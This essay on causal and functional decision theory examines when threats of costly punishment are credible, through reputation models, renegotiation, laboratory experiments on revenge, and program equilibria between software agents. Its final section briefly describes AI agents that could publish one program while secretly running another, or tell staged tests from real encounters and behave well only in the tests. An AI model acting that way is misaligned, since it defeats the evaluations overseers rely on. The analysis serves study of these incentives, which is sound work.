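Milgrom and Roberts reached the same conclusion without supposing that B might enjoy punishing. In their model B always loses something by punishing, but opponents think there is a small probability that B follows a fixed rule, such as punishing everyone. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that opponents might think this because B may be playing a larger game in which punishing makes sense, or may have precommitted without the opponents knowing. They also note that if B is a firm, many people make its decisions jointly, and those decisions need not maximize anything. Milgrom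 and Roberts find that a reputation is worth more, and that an agent will give up more to build it, the more often the agent can use it and the shorter the wait between uses.

Opponents may have reputations to protect too. Kreps and Wilson consider a single A who meets B many times and who may be unyielding, meaning that it gains by defecting even when B punishes it. Each side tries to outlast the other, like players in the commitment race who each hope the other will adapt. As in that race, B is better placed to hold firm, because it risks less for a larger gain. In their continuous-time version of the model, a 1 percent chance that B is vengeful balances a chance of about 16 percent that A is unyielding. If both chances are 1 percent, A gives way at once about 94 percent of the time. Otherwise the two fight until one gives in, or until it becomes clear that neither ever will.

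### What a patient punisher can secure

These results depend on which doubt the opponents have. A small chance that B *never* punishes would not help B. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get any result by choosing the right doubt. Fudenberg and Maskin proved something close to this. In long games with a fixed end and several players who stay throughout, a suitable slight doubt about the players allows almost any payoffs permitted by the ordinary folk theorem to arise in equilibrium.

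Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a result that depends much less on this choice. In their model, a lasting player faces an endless series of one-off opponents, each of whom has seen all earlier play. Opponents may have any theories about the lasting player, as long as they give some probability to its always doing what it would most like to commit to, which for B is punishing every defection. As δ approaches 1, B's average payoff in every Nash equilibrium must then be close to 0 or higher, since 0 is what B would get in this game if opponents believed its commitment. This rules out the equilibria in which everyone defects against a patient B forever.

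Wolitzky's proof limits how many times opponents will defect against a B that always punishes. An opponent who defects must have thought the probability of punishment was at most 2/3. If B then punishes, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability that B always punishes by at least 3/2. Starting from 1 percent, 11 such increases bring it to at least 86 percent, and a twelfth would take it above 100 percent, which is impossible. So B will face at most 11 defections, however long the game lasts. B's equilibrium payoff must be at least what B would get by always punishing, because B could always choose to do that.

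The guarantee is strong only if B is very patient. In the worst case, all 11 defections come at the start, and B's discounted average payoff per round is about −0.63 with δ at 0.99. It is about −4.1 with δ at 0.9. With δ at 0.8 it is below −5, so B would do better by giving up.

Levine and Fudenberg warn that their result needs modifying when the players don't move at the same time, because opponents may never see how the lasting player would have responded. This isn't a problem in the punishment game. Opponents who cooperate learn nothing about B's response, but B then gets 0 and doesn't need to show them. Someone who doubts a threat tests it, which gives the threatener a chance to build a reputation. The problem would matter a great deal for an assurance, such as the promise of Hume's farmer to return a neighbour's help. A neighbour who doubts the promise never helps, so the farmer never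 gets a chance to keep it.

The guarantee also depends on each opponent playing B only once. If the same A returns every round, A may accept punishment for a while in the hope that B will stop. Wolitzky describes a result by Schmidt that still protects a player like B, because punishing defection already holds A to the worst payoff B can force on it. But this result requires B to be much more patient than A. If they are equally patient, each may hold out as long as the other, and there is no general guarantee.

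### Where reputation fails

A CDT agent never punishes in a known last round or in a one-off encounter that nobody else will hear about. With a 1 percent doubt, it also stops punishing reliably a dozen rounds before the end. An FDT agent whose opponents predict it perfectly would get 0 over 100 rounds, compared with −55 for the CDT agent, because even the last opponent would expect punishment.

The FDT agent has this advantage only if opponents can predict its behaviour in the last round. Suppose they know only B's record. Punishing in every round except the last produces the same record, up to that point, as always punishing. The last opponent would therefore act the same way under either policy, so an FDT agent should not punish that opponent's defection, just as a CDT agent would not. The two theories therefore agree even in the last round, unless A has some insight into how B makes decisions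 beyond B's reputation.

Acts that nobody sees can't build a reputation. In the formula above, v is then 0, and a CDT agent has no reason to punish, however patient it is. Partial information can be nearly as bad. If later opponents see that B harmed half the people it dealt with, but not which of them had defected, they can't tell whether B punishes defectors or harms people at random, which would give them no reason to cooperate. Wolitzky presents a later theorem by Fudenberg and Levine that covers such cases. Several strategies may look almost the same to opponents, and the theorem guarantees B only the payoff it would get if they responded to the one that was worst for B.

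Reputations based on noisy evidence may also fade. Wolitzky reports a theorem by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson about long-lived players who are tempted to depart from the behaviour they are known for. Once opponents are confident about such a player, a single lapse hardly changes their minds, so the player lapses now and then. Eventually, opponents learn from these lapses what the player is really like. B would face this temptation if some opponents defected by accident, since it would then sometimes have to punish to keep its reputation. Even a small chance that a player's character changes from time to time can restore the incentive to maintain a reputation, because opponents then never become confident enough to ignore a lapse.

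Changeable identities weaken reputation in a different way. Suppose B can take a new name after letting a defection pass, and opponents trust newcomers. If B loses less than 1 point by changing names, it will never punish, since it loses 1 point by punishing. Opponents can remove this temptation by distrusting every newcomer, but that also penalizes newcomers who would have punished. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that social mobility similarly weakens reputation, since people who move around have fewer chances to use a reputation and less reason to build one. For software, it is even less clear what counts as the same agent with the same record.

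A punisher who is unlikely to survive gains little from a reputation. Kreps and Wilson find that if δ is below 1/6, the same threshold as in the game with no fixed end, an ordinary B does not punish even the first defection, however many rounds are scheduled. Opponents then cooperate only if they think B is more than 2/3 likely to be vengeful, as in a single encounter. The government in Kavka's paradox is in this position if a nuclear attack leaves it with no future dealings to protect. Reputation therefore can't make CDT and FDT agree in the cases philosophers have argued about most.

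Finally, when the last round is known, deterrence fails if it is common knowledge that B is an ordinary causal reasoner. Common knowledge is a much stronger condition than everyone knowing this. Milgrom and Roberts give an example with two opponents, which we can adapt to our payoffs. The example has three possible situations.

| Situation | Probability | Is B vengeful? | What the second opponent knows |
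|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 percent | Yes | That the situation is 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 20 percent | No | That the situation is 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 20 percent | No | That B is ordinary |

The first opponent always knows the situation. B knows whether it is vengeful, but an ordinary B can't tell situation 2 from situation 3.

Suppose the situation is in fact 3, so both opponents know that B is ordinary. If the first one defects, B thinks there is an even chance that the second is still unsure whether B is ordinary. An unsure opponent would think B was 75 percent likely to be vengeful and would cooperate, unless B had just revealed that it was ordinary by leaving a defection unpunished. Punishing therefore lowers B's payoff by 1 but raises its expected payoff from the second opponent by 2.5, so B would punish. The first opponent foresees this and cooperates, despite knowing that B is ordinary, because B's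 uncertainty about what the second opponent knows gives B a reason to punish.

A CDT agent facing a known last round relies on its opponents being unsure how it reasons. If its reasoning were common knowledge, it would get −5 in every round. But an FDT agent does best when its opponents understand it perfectly, because they then know that it will punish them.

### Agreeing to skip the punishment

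Cancelling a punishment benefits both players, which is a problem for reputation as well as for precommitment. If A and B will meet again and can talk, A can propose that they overlook the defection and go back to cooperating.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, think that the possibility of renegotiation undermines many of the threats used in folk theorems. If two players believe they can cooperate, it seems odd for them to abandon cooperation, to their mutual loss, just because one cheated once. But if they are always ready to resume cooperating, cheating has no penalty. Subgame perfection doesn't rule out such threats, because it requires only that neither player would want to abandon the punishment alone, not that both wouldn't agree to abandon it together.

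Farrell and Maskin therefore propose a stricter test. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of the continuations it prescribes after different histories is better for both players than another. They find that, for two patient players, a punishment passes roughly when it keeps the cheater below their usual payoff and gives the punisher at least as much as cooperation did. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, later found a mistake in the proof and repaired it under slightly stricter conditions.

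In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the cheater can do penance by cooperating for a few rounds while the victim defects. The victim gains from this, and so has no reason to end it early. Costly punishment is the kind that Farrell and Maskin distrust, because B gets −6 from punishing and 0 from cooperation. Their theorem covers games in which both players move at once, so it is only a guide to the punishment game, where B decides after seeing a defection.

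B can answer that A could make the same proposal next time. If B expects leniency to bring a defection in every later round, the earlier calculation applies and B should refuse whenever δ is above 1/6. That expectation is more plausible here than in the usual proof of the folk theorem. A review of *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) notes that in the usual proof, a victim punishes only because the original wrongdoer would otherwise punish the victim for failing to. It is hard to believe that a wrongdoer who has just asked for mercy would do this. In the punishment game, a player who has been let off can "punish" B's leniency by defecting again, which that player would like to do anyway.

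A fine would avoid much of the problem. *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013) makes this point about cartels. A price war hurts every member, so members are tempted to ignore a violation. If the violator has to compensate the others, they have no reason to ignore it. If A could pay B 5 after defecting, A would end up with −1 and B with 0, so A would regret having defected and B would want to collect. A fine makes costly punishment rarer, but A will pay only if refusing would be worse, so B still needs a believable threat to punish A for not paying.

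Renegotiation need not destroy cooperation altogether. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, show that in almost every two-player game, sufficiently patient players have an equilibrium that passes the weak test and is efficient. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* points out that these definitions don't cover what happens when one player proposes to skip a punishment and the other refuses. If B loses nothing by refusing, A's proposal threatens deterrence much less.

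The problem is also smaller when many others are watching. *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement* (Ali, Miller and Yang, 2017) studies groups in which many partners punish anyone who cheats one of them. It finds that the possibility of renegotiation doesn't weaken enforcement at all if everyone can see everything. A public record protects B in a similar way when B meets a series of one-off opponents. A and B may both want to skip the punishment, but later opponents, who are not party to that agreement, will see that B was lenient and defect. The deal therefore gains B 1 now and loses it 5 in each later round.

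If A and B can keep the deal secret and will never meet again, a CDT agent in B's position accepts it, but an FDT agent refuses if A was likely enough to have foreseen B's answer before deciding to defect.

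## Experiments with people, and the desire for revenge as an explanation

A causal reasoner who cares only about its own payoff won't punish a partner it will never meet again if no one else will find out, but many people will. Experimenters have tested this by having participants play games for real money while removing, one at a time, the ways punishment could later benefit the punisher.

### Punishing strangers

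*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) describes an experiment in which 112 students in Zurich played in groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed gave each of the four members 0.4 tokens, so the group gained but the contributor lost 0.6. In half the rounds, students could then see what the others had contributed and pay to punish them. Each punishment point took away 10 percent of the target's earnings from that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30.

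For 72 of the students, the computer formed new groups at random in every round. The other 40 stayed in the same groups, but their screens listed the other members in a random order, so nobody could follow one person's behaviour from round to round. Everyone knew which round would be the last, so backward induction predicts that selfish players will not punish or contribute in either case.

| Average contribution (out of 20) | Without punishment: all rounds | Without punishment: last round | With punishment: all rounds | With punishment: last round |
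|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups every round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

The further someone's contribution fell below the average of the others, the more punishment they received. In groups that played the first rounds without punishment, contributions jumped in the first round that allowed it, before anyone had punished. Participants evidently expected punishment, although nobody had threatened it.

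The students in changing groups still had a small chance of meeting again. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in a longer version of the paper, describe two further sessions in which 48 people could punish but never met the same person twice. They punished low contributors about as heavily as those students did, and kept doing so in the final round, when punishing could not earn them any money.

They might still have punished for the sake of the strangers their target would meet next. This would have been reasonable, since in the changing groups 78 percent of punishments led the target to contribute more in the following round. *Unobserved Punishment Supports Cooperation* (Fudenberg and Pathak, 2010) tested this explanation by concealing all punishment until the end of the session. People still punished, and cooperated as much as when they learned of punishments after every round. Fudenberg and Pathak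 conclude that simple versions of the altruistic explanation are wrong. They also think the result counts against the theory that people punish because they mistake a single encounter for a repeated one, since punishment that stays secret until the end can't influence later rounds.

### Punishment that the target never discovers

Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, went further and arranged for some targets never to learn of their punishment. Each of 111 men played 54 one-off games with different partners. He could entrust 5 Swiss francs to another player, the trustee, who received a multiple of this amount and could return none, a quarter or half of it. The first player then got another 5 francs and could spend any part of it to reduce the trustee's payment by twice as much. In some games, a letter would tell the trustee about the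 punishment. In others, he wouldn't be told, and he couldn't work it out from his final payment because he didn't know how much he had originally received.

Even when punishment was secret, players spent more on punishing trustees who returned nothing than on punishing those who returned a fair share. They punished less when a computer had chosen the amount returned, so they were not simply evening out incomes. But they punished more often and more heavily when the trustee would find out. Some may have wanted to teach the trustee a lesson, and some may have wanted him to feel bad.

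When asked afterwards about their motives, the players rated deterrence 3.06 out of 5 on average and retribution only 1.75. Their deterrence ratings matched their behaviour fairly well, but their retribution ratings did not predict it. Crockett and colleagues suggest that people may not understand their desire for retribution or want to admit it. We therefore can't learn how people reason about punishment just by asking them.

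Reputation still matters to punishers. People pay more to punish a wrong done to someone else when others will know about it, even if only the experimenter will know. Since experimenters can usually see what participants choose, few laboratory studies rule out concern for reputation completely.

Researchers also disagree about whether uninvolved witnesses punish for the sake of fairness. Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do humans really punish altruistically*, found that victims punished unfair players but witnesses didn't, and that witnesses felt envy rather than moral anger. In the experiment by Crockett and colleagues, witnesses did punish, though less than victims did. Both studies found that victims punish, and B is a victim.

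### Revenge against people who cooperate

People who want revenge don't always punish defectors. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, and members could pay 1 token to take 3 away from another member. In every city, people punished those who had contributed less than they had. In some cities, they were just as harsh on those who had contributed as much as they had or more. Punishment of these equal or higher contributors was rarest in Boston and most common in Muscat.

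People seem to punish cooperators partly in revenge for earlier punishment. Across the sample, people who had been punished more in one round spent more on punishing cooperators in the next. They didn't know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. Where people often punished cooperators, punishment did little to make low contributors give more. Average contributions ranged from 29 percent of the tokens in the least cooperative city to 90 percent in the most cooperative.

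Some of this retaliation may have been strategic. The groups stayed together, so low contributors could hope to discourage others from punishing them again. In the punishment game, the equivalent would be A taking revenge on B for punishing a defection. This would increase what B loses by punishing, so a desire for revenge can protect wrongdoers as well as their victims.

### How a threat can make someone want to punish

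In these experiments, nobody could announce a punishment beforehand. In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith investigate whether a non-binding message can make punishment more likely. They think it can, because people get angrier about a bad outcome if they expected a better one.

In one version of their game, the first player can share, which gives the first player $7 and the second $13, or grab. After a grab, the second player can accept $3 and leave the first with $17, or punish, which leaves both with nothing. The moves come in the same order as in the punishment game. In the model, the second player's utility is

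own money − θ × frustration × the other player's money.

Here θ measures how strongly frustration makes a player want to hurt the other. Frustration is the amount the player expected before the other's move minus the most they can still get, or zero if they can still get at least as much as they expected.

Suppose the second player was sure that the first would share. If the first player grabs instead, the second player's frustration is 13 − 3 = 10. Accepting is then worth 3 − 170θ and punishing is worth 0, so the second player punishes if θ is greater than 3/170, or about 0.018. If the second player expected a grab, frustration is zero and accepting is better for any θ.

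If the second player is irritable enough, the game therefore has two equilibria. In one, both players expect sharing, and a grab would provoke punishment. In the other, both expect a grab, and the second player accepts it. A threat by the second player can move them from the grabbing equilibrium to the sharing one. If the first player believes the threat, and the second player knows this, the second player starts to expect sharing. A grab would then disappoint the second player, giving them a reason to carry out the threat.

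The same thing can happen in the punishment game if we treat its payoffs as material gains and losses and add anger separately. If B expected cooperation, a defection causes frustration of 0 − (−5) = 5. Not punishing is worth −5 − 20θ to B, and punishing is worth −6 + 10θ, so B punishes if θ is above 1/30. B still follows CDT, but its preferences now depend on what it expected earlier.

Dufwenberg, Li and Smith tested the model with 294 participants at Virginia Tech. Each played 20 rounds with randomly chosen partners. Punishing a grab cost the second player between $1 and $5. In half the sessions, second players could send a short message before the first player's final decision. In a longer version of the game, the first player had to grab twice, and the second player could send the message between the two grabs.

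Messages raised the proportion of games that ended in sharing from 41 to 58 percent. More than half of the messages were threats, and these had more effect than other messages.

| After the second player's message | First player shares | Second player punishes a grab |
|---|---|---|
| Short game, threat | 66% | 43% |
| Short game, other message | 46% | 18% |
| Long game, threat | 55% | 43% |
| Long game, other message | 34% | 23% |

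Overall, second players punished about 30 percent of grabs whether or not they could send messages. But this figure includes only players whose partners had grabbed, and first players may have avoided grabbing from people who seemed likely to retaliate. The plans that players reported in every round avoid this problem. In the short game, messages raised the average planned probability of punishing from 38 to 45 percent. First players' estimates of that probability rose much more, from 41 to 60 percent, so some of the deterrence came from threats that the senders did not intend to carry out.

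The link between threatening and punishing is hard to interpret because players chose when to threaten. The same person was more likely to punish in rounds where they had made a threat, but they may have made it because they already meant to punish. Players who had thought sharing more likely were also more likely to punish a grab, which gives some support to the model. But threats still predicted punishment after the analysis controlled for these expectations, so disappointment probably isn't the whole explanation. Some people may also punish because they dislike going back on their word.

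Players were less willing to take revenge when it cost more. In the short game without messages, second players punished about 65 percent of grabs when punishment cost them $1, but only 8 percent when it cost $5. At the $1 cost, grabbing therefore earned first players about $6.60 on average, less than the $9 from sharing. At the $5 cost, grabbing earned them almost $14, compared with $5 from sharing.

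### A causal reasoner who wants revenge

Schwarz uses this kind of motive to argue that an agent can get much of the benefit of FDT without following it. In his blackmail example, the victim could be so proud that he would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than pay. Under CDT he should then refuse, and a blackmailer who knew this would leave him alone. Schwarz says that if he wanted an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build a causal reasoner who cares what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks people almost never face problems like that.

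In the punishment game, suppose again that the payoffs are only material, and that revenge is worth r to B. Punishing is then worth −6 + r to B, which is better than the −5 from not punishing if r is greater than 1. In that case A expects punishment and cooperates, as in MacIntosh's proposal for B to revise its aims.

But a vengeful CDT agent doesn't always act as an FDT agent would. The table compares B's material payoffs under three ways of choosing. The vengeful agent's r is set at 2, and the FDT agent has no taste for revenge.

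| B's situation | CDT, no taste for revenge | CDT, revenge worth 2 | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A predicts B perfectly and responds | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| A would defect anyway, and B knows it | −5 | −6 | −5 |
| A predicts B perfectly and responds, but punishing lowers B's payoff by 95 | −5 | −5 | 0 |

The vengeful agent punishes people it could never have deterred, and fails to deter others when punishing would be too costly. B could avoid both mistakes if its desire for revenge grew with the cost of punishing and disappeared when A couldn't have foreseen the punishment. A desire that fitted every case would reproduce FDT's recommendations, and we would need FDT, or something like it, to work out what the desire should be.

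A desire for revenge also helps a causal reasoner only with threats. It gives them no reason to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker or to return a neighbour's help with the harvest. They would need other feelings for that, such as guilt or gratitude.

Schwarz's proposal also differs from FDT in that it is about what it would be useful for an agent to want, rather than what the agent should do given what it already wants.

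### When a taste for revenge pays

The idea that emotions make threats credible is older than FDT. The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank proposed it in the late 1980s, and Fehr and Gächter take it from them. One of Frank's examples is the American petrol shortage of 1979, when drivers got into fistfights over places in the queue and someone shot a driver dead for pushing in. Anger seems a likelier reason for such attacks than hope of future benefit, since the drivers would probably never meet again.

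People also expect this anger. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 people to imagine meeting a group member who had contributed only 2 tokens after they and the others had contributed between 14 and 18. On average, they rated their anger at 5.7 out of 7. When they imagined being the low contributor, they expected the others' anger to be 6.3. Someone who expects this much anger has a reason to contribute even if nobody makes a threat.

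It is less obvious why evolution would produce people who harm themselves to get revenge. Frank argues that others can recognize an angry disposition before deciding how to treat someone, partly because people find it hard to fake or hide their emotions. In the early 1990s, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari developed a way to study such questions formally. In their approach, people do whatever best satisfies their preferences, but those preferences become more or less common depending on the material payoffs they bring.

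We can apply this approach to the punishment game by supposing that some players in B's position are vengeful and always punish, while the rest never do. If A can't tell them apart, A cooperates when more than 2/3 of these players are vengeful and defects when fewer are. When A defects, a vengeful B gets −6 and an ordinary one −5, so vengeful players become rarer. Above 2/3, both types get 0, but if anyone defects by mistake, the vengeful again do slightly worse. Their share eventually falls below 2/3, and the threat of punishment no longer deters A. So vengefulness doesn't survive if nobody can detect it.

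Suppose A can judge B's type correctly 90 percent of the time. When few people are vengeful, most who look vengeful are ordinary people A has misjudged, so A still defects against everyone. Once more than about 18 percent of the population is vengeful, A has reason to cooperate with anyone who looks vengeful and defect against the rest. A vengeful B then gets −0.6 on average and an ordinary B gets −4.5, so vengeful players become more common. This continues until they reach about 95 percent, when A finds it safer to cooperate with everyone. Ordinary players then have a slight advantage if people sometimes defect by mistake, so a few survive.

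If A's judgments were right 99 percent of the time, the vengeful would need to make up only about 2 percent of the population at the start. But ordinary players would also gain by learning to look angry, which would make A's judgments less reliable. The calculation also assumes that the players in A's position don't evolve to ignore threats.

The average payoffs of −0.6 and −4.5 are the same as those of an FDT agent and a CDT agent, respectively, whose opponents predict them with 90 percent accuracy. Both explanations require A to know something about B before moving, since A has to predict B's decision in the FDT account and detect B's preferences in the evolutionary one. The evolutionary account doesn't require reasoning about predictions, however, because a visible preference causes A to act differently, and natural selection can favour that preference through its ordinary effects.

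*Winners Don't Punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which 104 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with anonymous partners, so they couldn't recognize a punisher in advance. After each round, there was a 75 percent chance of another with the same partner. Some participants could only cooperate or defect, while others could also pay 1 unit to make their partner lose 4. The option to punish raised cooperation from 21 to 52 percent of decisions in one version of the game and from 43 to 60 percent in the other, but it didn't significantly change average earnings. The people who punished most tended to earn least, and in one version none of the five highest earners ever punished. The most successful players usually responded to defection by defecting.

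This fits the prediction that people don't gain from revenge if nobody can detect it beforehand, but the experiment didn't test that prediction directly. Its participants could also retaliate by defecting, which gained them 1 unit and took 1 from their partner. B has no such option in the punishment game. The result also doesn't show that punishers always lose in the long run. Engelmann and Nikiforakis describe an experiment in which groups stayed together for 50 rounds and punishment increased both cooperation and earnings, although they point out that it limited how people could punish.

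Dreber and colleagues argue that human instincts developed in small groups, where people met repeatedly and usually heard what others had done. If so, people may feel a desire for revenge in an anonymous laboratory because reputation made revenge useful to their ancestors. Fudenberg and Pathak's result doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that participants weren't punishing to affect later rounds, and someone can act on an inherited desire without planning to influence anyone.

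### Why the choices don't reveal a decision theory

If people who punish strangers cared only about money, FDT, like CDT, would not usually advise them to punish. In Fehr and Gächter's changing groups, the other players knew nothing about a particular punisher, so they could base their expectations only on what people generally do. Those expectations would have been the same if that one person had not punished low contributions. Only a participant who thought that many of the others shared their decision procedure would have had a reason under FDT to punish. To explain why anyone else punished, we need to suppose that they cared about something besides money, whichever theory they followed.

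The experiment with threats is a better candidate, because the first player can learn something about the sender from a message. Even so, the two explanations predict much the same behaviour. In the model based on anger, people punish less often as the cost rises. So does an FDT agent, because it needs a more accurate predictor when punishing costs more. With the payoffs that Dufwenberg, Li and Smith used, the required accuracy rises from 52 percent when punishing costs $1 to 60 percent when it costs $5. Their finding about expectations is also ambiguous. People who expected sharing may have punished because a grab disappointed them, or because they thought the first player had taken their likely response into account.

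An experimenter could try to separate the explanations by varying how much A knows about B. After a defection, B would learn whether A had seen an accurate forecast of B's response or had known nothing about B. If B cared only about money and followed FDT, B would punish only in the first case, while someone who simply wanted revenge would punish in both. But people might be angrier with someone who had known what to expect and defected anyway. In that case, a causal reasoner acting on anger would behave as an FDT agent would.

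Fudenberg and Pathak warn of a similar problem in explaining costly punishment generally. Any theory can fit any behaviour if its advocates can freely change the motives they assume people have from one situation to the next. To identify someone's decision theory from their choices, we first need to know what they want, and with people we infer that largely from their choices too.

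## What changes when agents can be copied, inspected and rewritten

A software agent's decision procedure is a file that an opponent may be able to read, run or copy, and that the agent itself may be able to change, whereas people can only guess at one another's procedures. These abilities affect how well A can predict punishment and how easily a CDT agent in B's position can turn itself into one that punishes.

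### Programs that read each other

*Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that can be compared with other files. In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an act. Each program receives the other's code and then chooses its player's act. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

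In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld explains the idea with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can keep $1 or give the other $3. Both players submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, give; otherwise, keep", so each ends up with $3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program keeps its $1, and the player who switched gets at most $1.

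Unlike B's punishment, refusing to give benefits the punisher. But a program can also carry out a costly punishment, because nobody reconsiders once the programs are running. In the punishment game, the players could submit these two programs.

- A's program: run B's program on the input "A has defected". If the result is punishment, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.
- B's program: if A has defected, punish.

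Both players get 0. If A submitted a program that defected, A would get −2, and if B submitted a lenient program, B would get −5, so this is an equilibrium. CDT recommends that B submit the punishing program, because its text causes A's program to cooperate. CDT and FDT therefore agree about what B should submit. The programs need not follow either theory, since they only apply a fixed rule.

However, "always defect" and "never punish" are also in equilibrium, and they give A 4 and B −5. According to Tennenholtz's folk theorem for program games, as stated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), any feasible payoffs can arise in equilibrium if each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold them to. In the punishment game, B can then get anything from −5 to 0, the same range that the folk theorem for repeated games allows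 a patient B. Being able to read each other's code makes both B's threat and A's resolve to defect regardless credible.

Programs that compare texts are also fragile. Oesterheld points out that two programs differ if one has an extra space or puts the same rule in reverse order, as in "if the programs are different, keep; otherwise, give". Suppose A's program cooperates only if B's matches an agreed text exactly, and B's developer has added a space. A defects and B punishes, leaving A with −2 and B with −6, although both developers wanted peace.

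One remedy is for a program to look for a proof of what the other will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a strict program that defects unless it can prove, within a set length, that the other will cooperate. Two copies of it cooperate if the permitted length is large enough. The paper also shows that the strict program defects against a trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, and that the trusting program cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so either both programs find their proofs or neither does. If both did, the trusting program would defect even though the strict one had proved that it would cooperate, which is impossible. So neither finds a proof, and each takes its default action.

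An agent that retaliates only when it has proof can lose to one that demands proof of good behaviour. B avoids this in the punishment game because it sees the defection before it responds. A still has to predict B, and proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed simulation instead. Its program cooperates with some small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise simulates how the other program would act towards it and does the same. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but each has a 5 percent chance of stopping, so the chain ends after 20 steps on average. In the game with dollars, always keeping earns $1.15 on average against this program, while giving earns $3. The punishment game is simpler because B's response need not depend on A's code, so A can run B's program on a defection without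 starting a chain.

Simulation works less well when more than one player might have defected first. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, two players can each give 3 to everyone or take 8 for themselves, and a third can move 3 from one of them to the other. If all cooperate, each gets 6. A lone defector gets 11, or 8 if the third player moves 3 away from them. The defector's payoff falls below 6, to 5, only if the other player also retaliates by taking 8. But if the third player simulates one of the two and sees a defection, it can't tell whether that player defected first or was retaliating. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, so that they can simulate one another at earlier stages of an imaginary repeated game and see who defected first. They prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's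 theorem allows.

### Seeing only part of the code

An opponent often knows less than an agent's full code. It may only be able to test the agent, or may know only which family of models the agent belongs to. Duclaux and colleagues ask when such partial information helps. If each player could switch to a program that looks the same to the other player but acts however its owner likes, the possible outcomes of pure equilibria are exactly those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. In the punishment game, B's published code would be no more credible than a verbal threat if B could secretly run something else.

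Testing has a similar weakness. If A stages a few defections to see how B responds, B can punish those and let the real one pass. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests can deter opportunism only if the agent can't distinguish them from real encounters. Knowing B's model family also doesn't establish whether B itself punishes. If 70 percent of a family's members punish, A should cooperate with any member it can't identify further, since 70 percent is more than 2/3. The lenient members are then as well protected as the others, just as people without a taste for revenge are protected when nobody can tell who has one.

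Most AI agents are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers that training adjusts. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) models agents whose behaviour responds directly to each other's numbers. In its simplest model, each agent has one number, which affects the other agent's behaviour γ times as strongly as it affects the agent's own. Each agent repeatedly adjusts its number in the direction that raises its own payoff. Cooperation starts to grow once γ exceeds a threshold that depends on the payoffs. In the game with dollars, this threshold is 1/3.

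The same method applies to B. A higher number makes B more likely to punish and A more likely to cooperate, and both probabilities start at 1/2. Raising B's number increases B's payoff if γ is above 1/11. This matches the earlier result that an FDT agent punishes when A's accuracy is above 6/11. At exactly 6/11, A cooperates 6/11 of the time if B's procedure punishes and 5/11 of the time if it doesn't, a difference of 1/11. Ordinary training can produce a retaliator under the same condition as FDT because A reads B's number after training has changed it.

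Training may also fail to find this solution. Todorov and colleagues let some networks learn how strongly to respond to each other. Those that started above the threshold reached high payoffs, but those that started with no response to each other often didn't.

### Rewriting after an opponent has taken a copy

A CDT agent that expects others to read its code has reason to rewrite itself as a retaliator. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) illustrates a limit to this reasoning with a CDT agent that is about to face a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. The agent would rewrite itself to cooperate before it is copied, because the copy will inherit the change, but not afterwards, because changing itself would no longer change the copy.

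Suppose that in the punishment game A copied B's code yesterday. This morning B learns of this and can rewrite itself. At noon A runs the copy to work out whether B rewrote itself and how B will respond, and then moves. B responds in the evening.

If B is a CDT agent, it reasons that nothing it does this morning can change yesterday's copy. Let q be the probability that A cooperates after running the copy. B expects −6(1 − q) if it rewrites itself to punish and −5(1 − q) if it doesn't, so rewriting never helps. The copy makes the same calculation, so A sees that B won't rewrite itself. A therefore defects, and B gets −5.

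An FDT agent treats its own choice and the copy's as one output. If that output is to punish, A learns this from the copy and cooperates, and B gets 0. The agent doesn't need to rewrite itself to get this result, because it would punish in the evening anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares think an FDT agent never has reason to switch to another theory in a fair problem.

| What A examined before moving | CDT agent that can't rewrite itself | CDT agent that can | FDT agent |
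|---|---|---|---|
| B's code as it is today | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Only yesterday's copy | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Nothing, and A defects regardless | −5 | −5 | −5 |

(The table gives B's payoffs when A predicts perfectly and B knows what A examined.)

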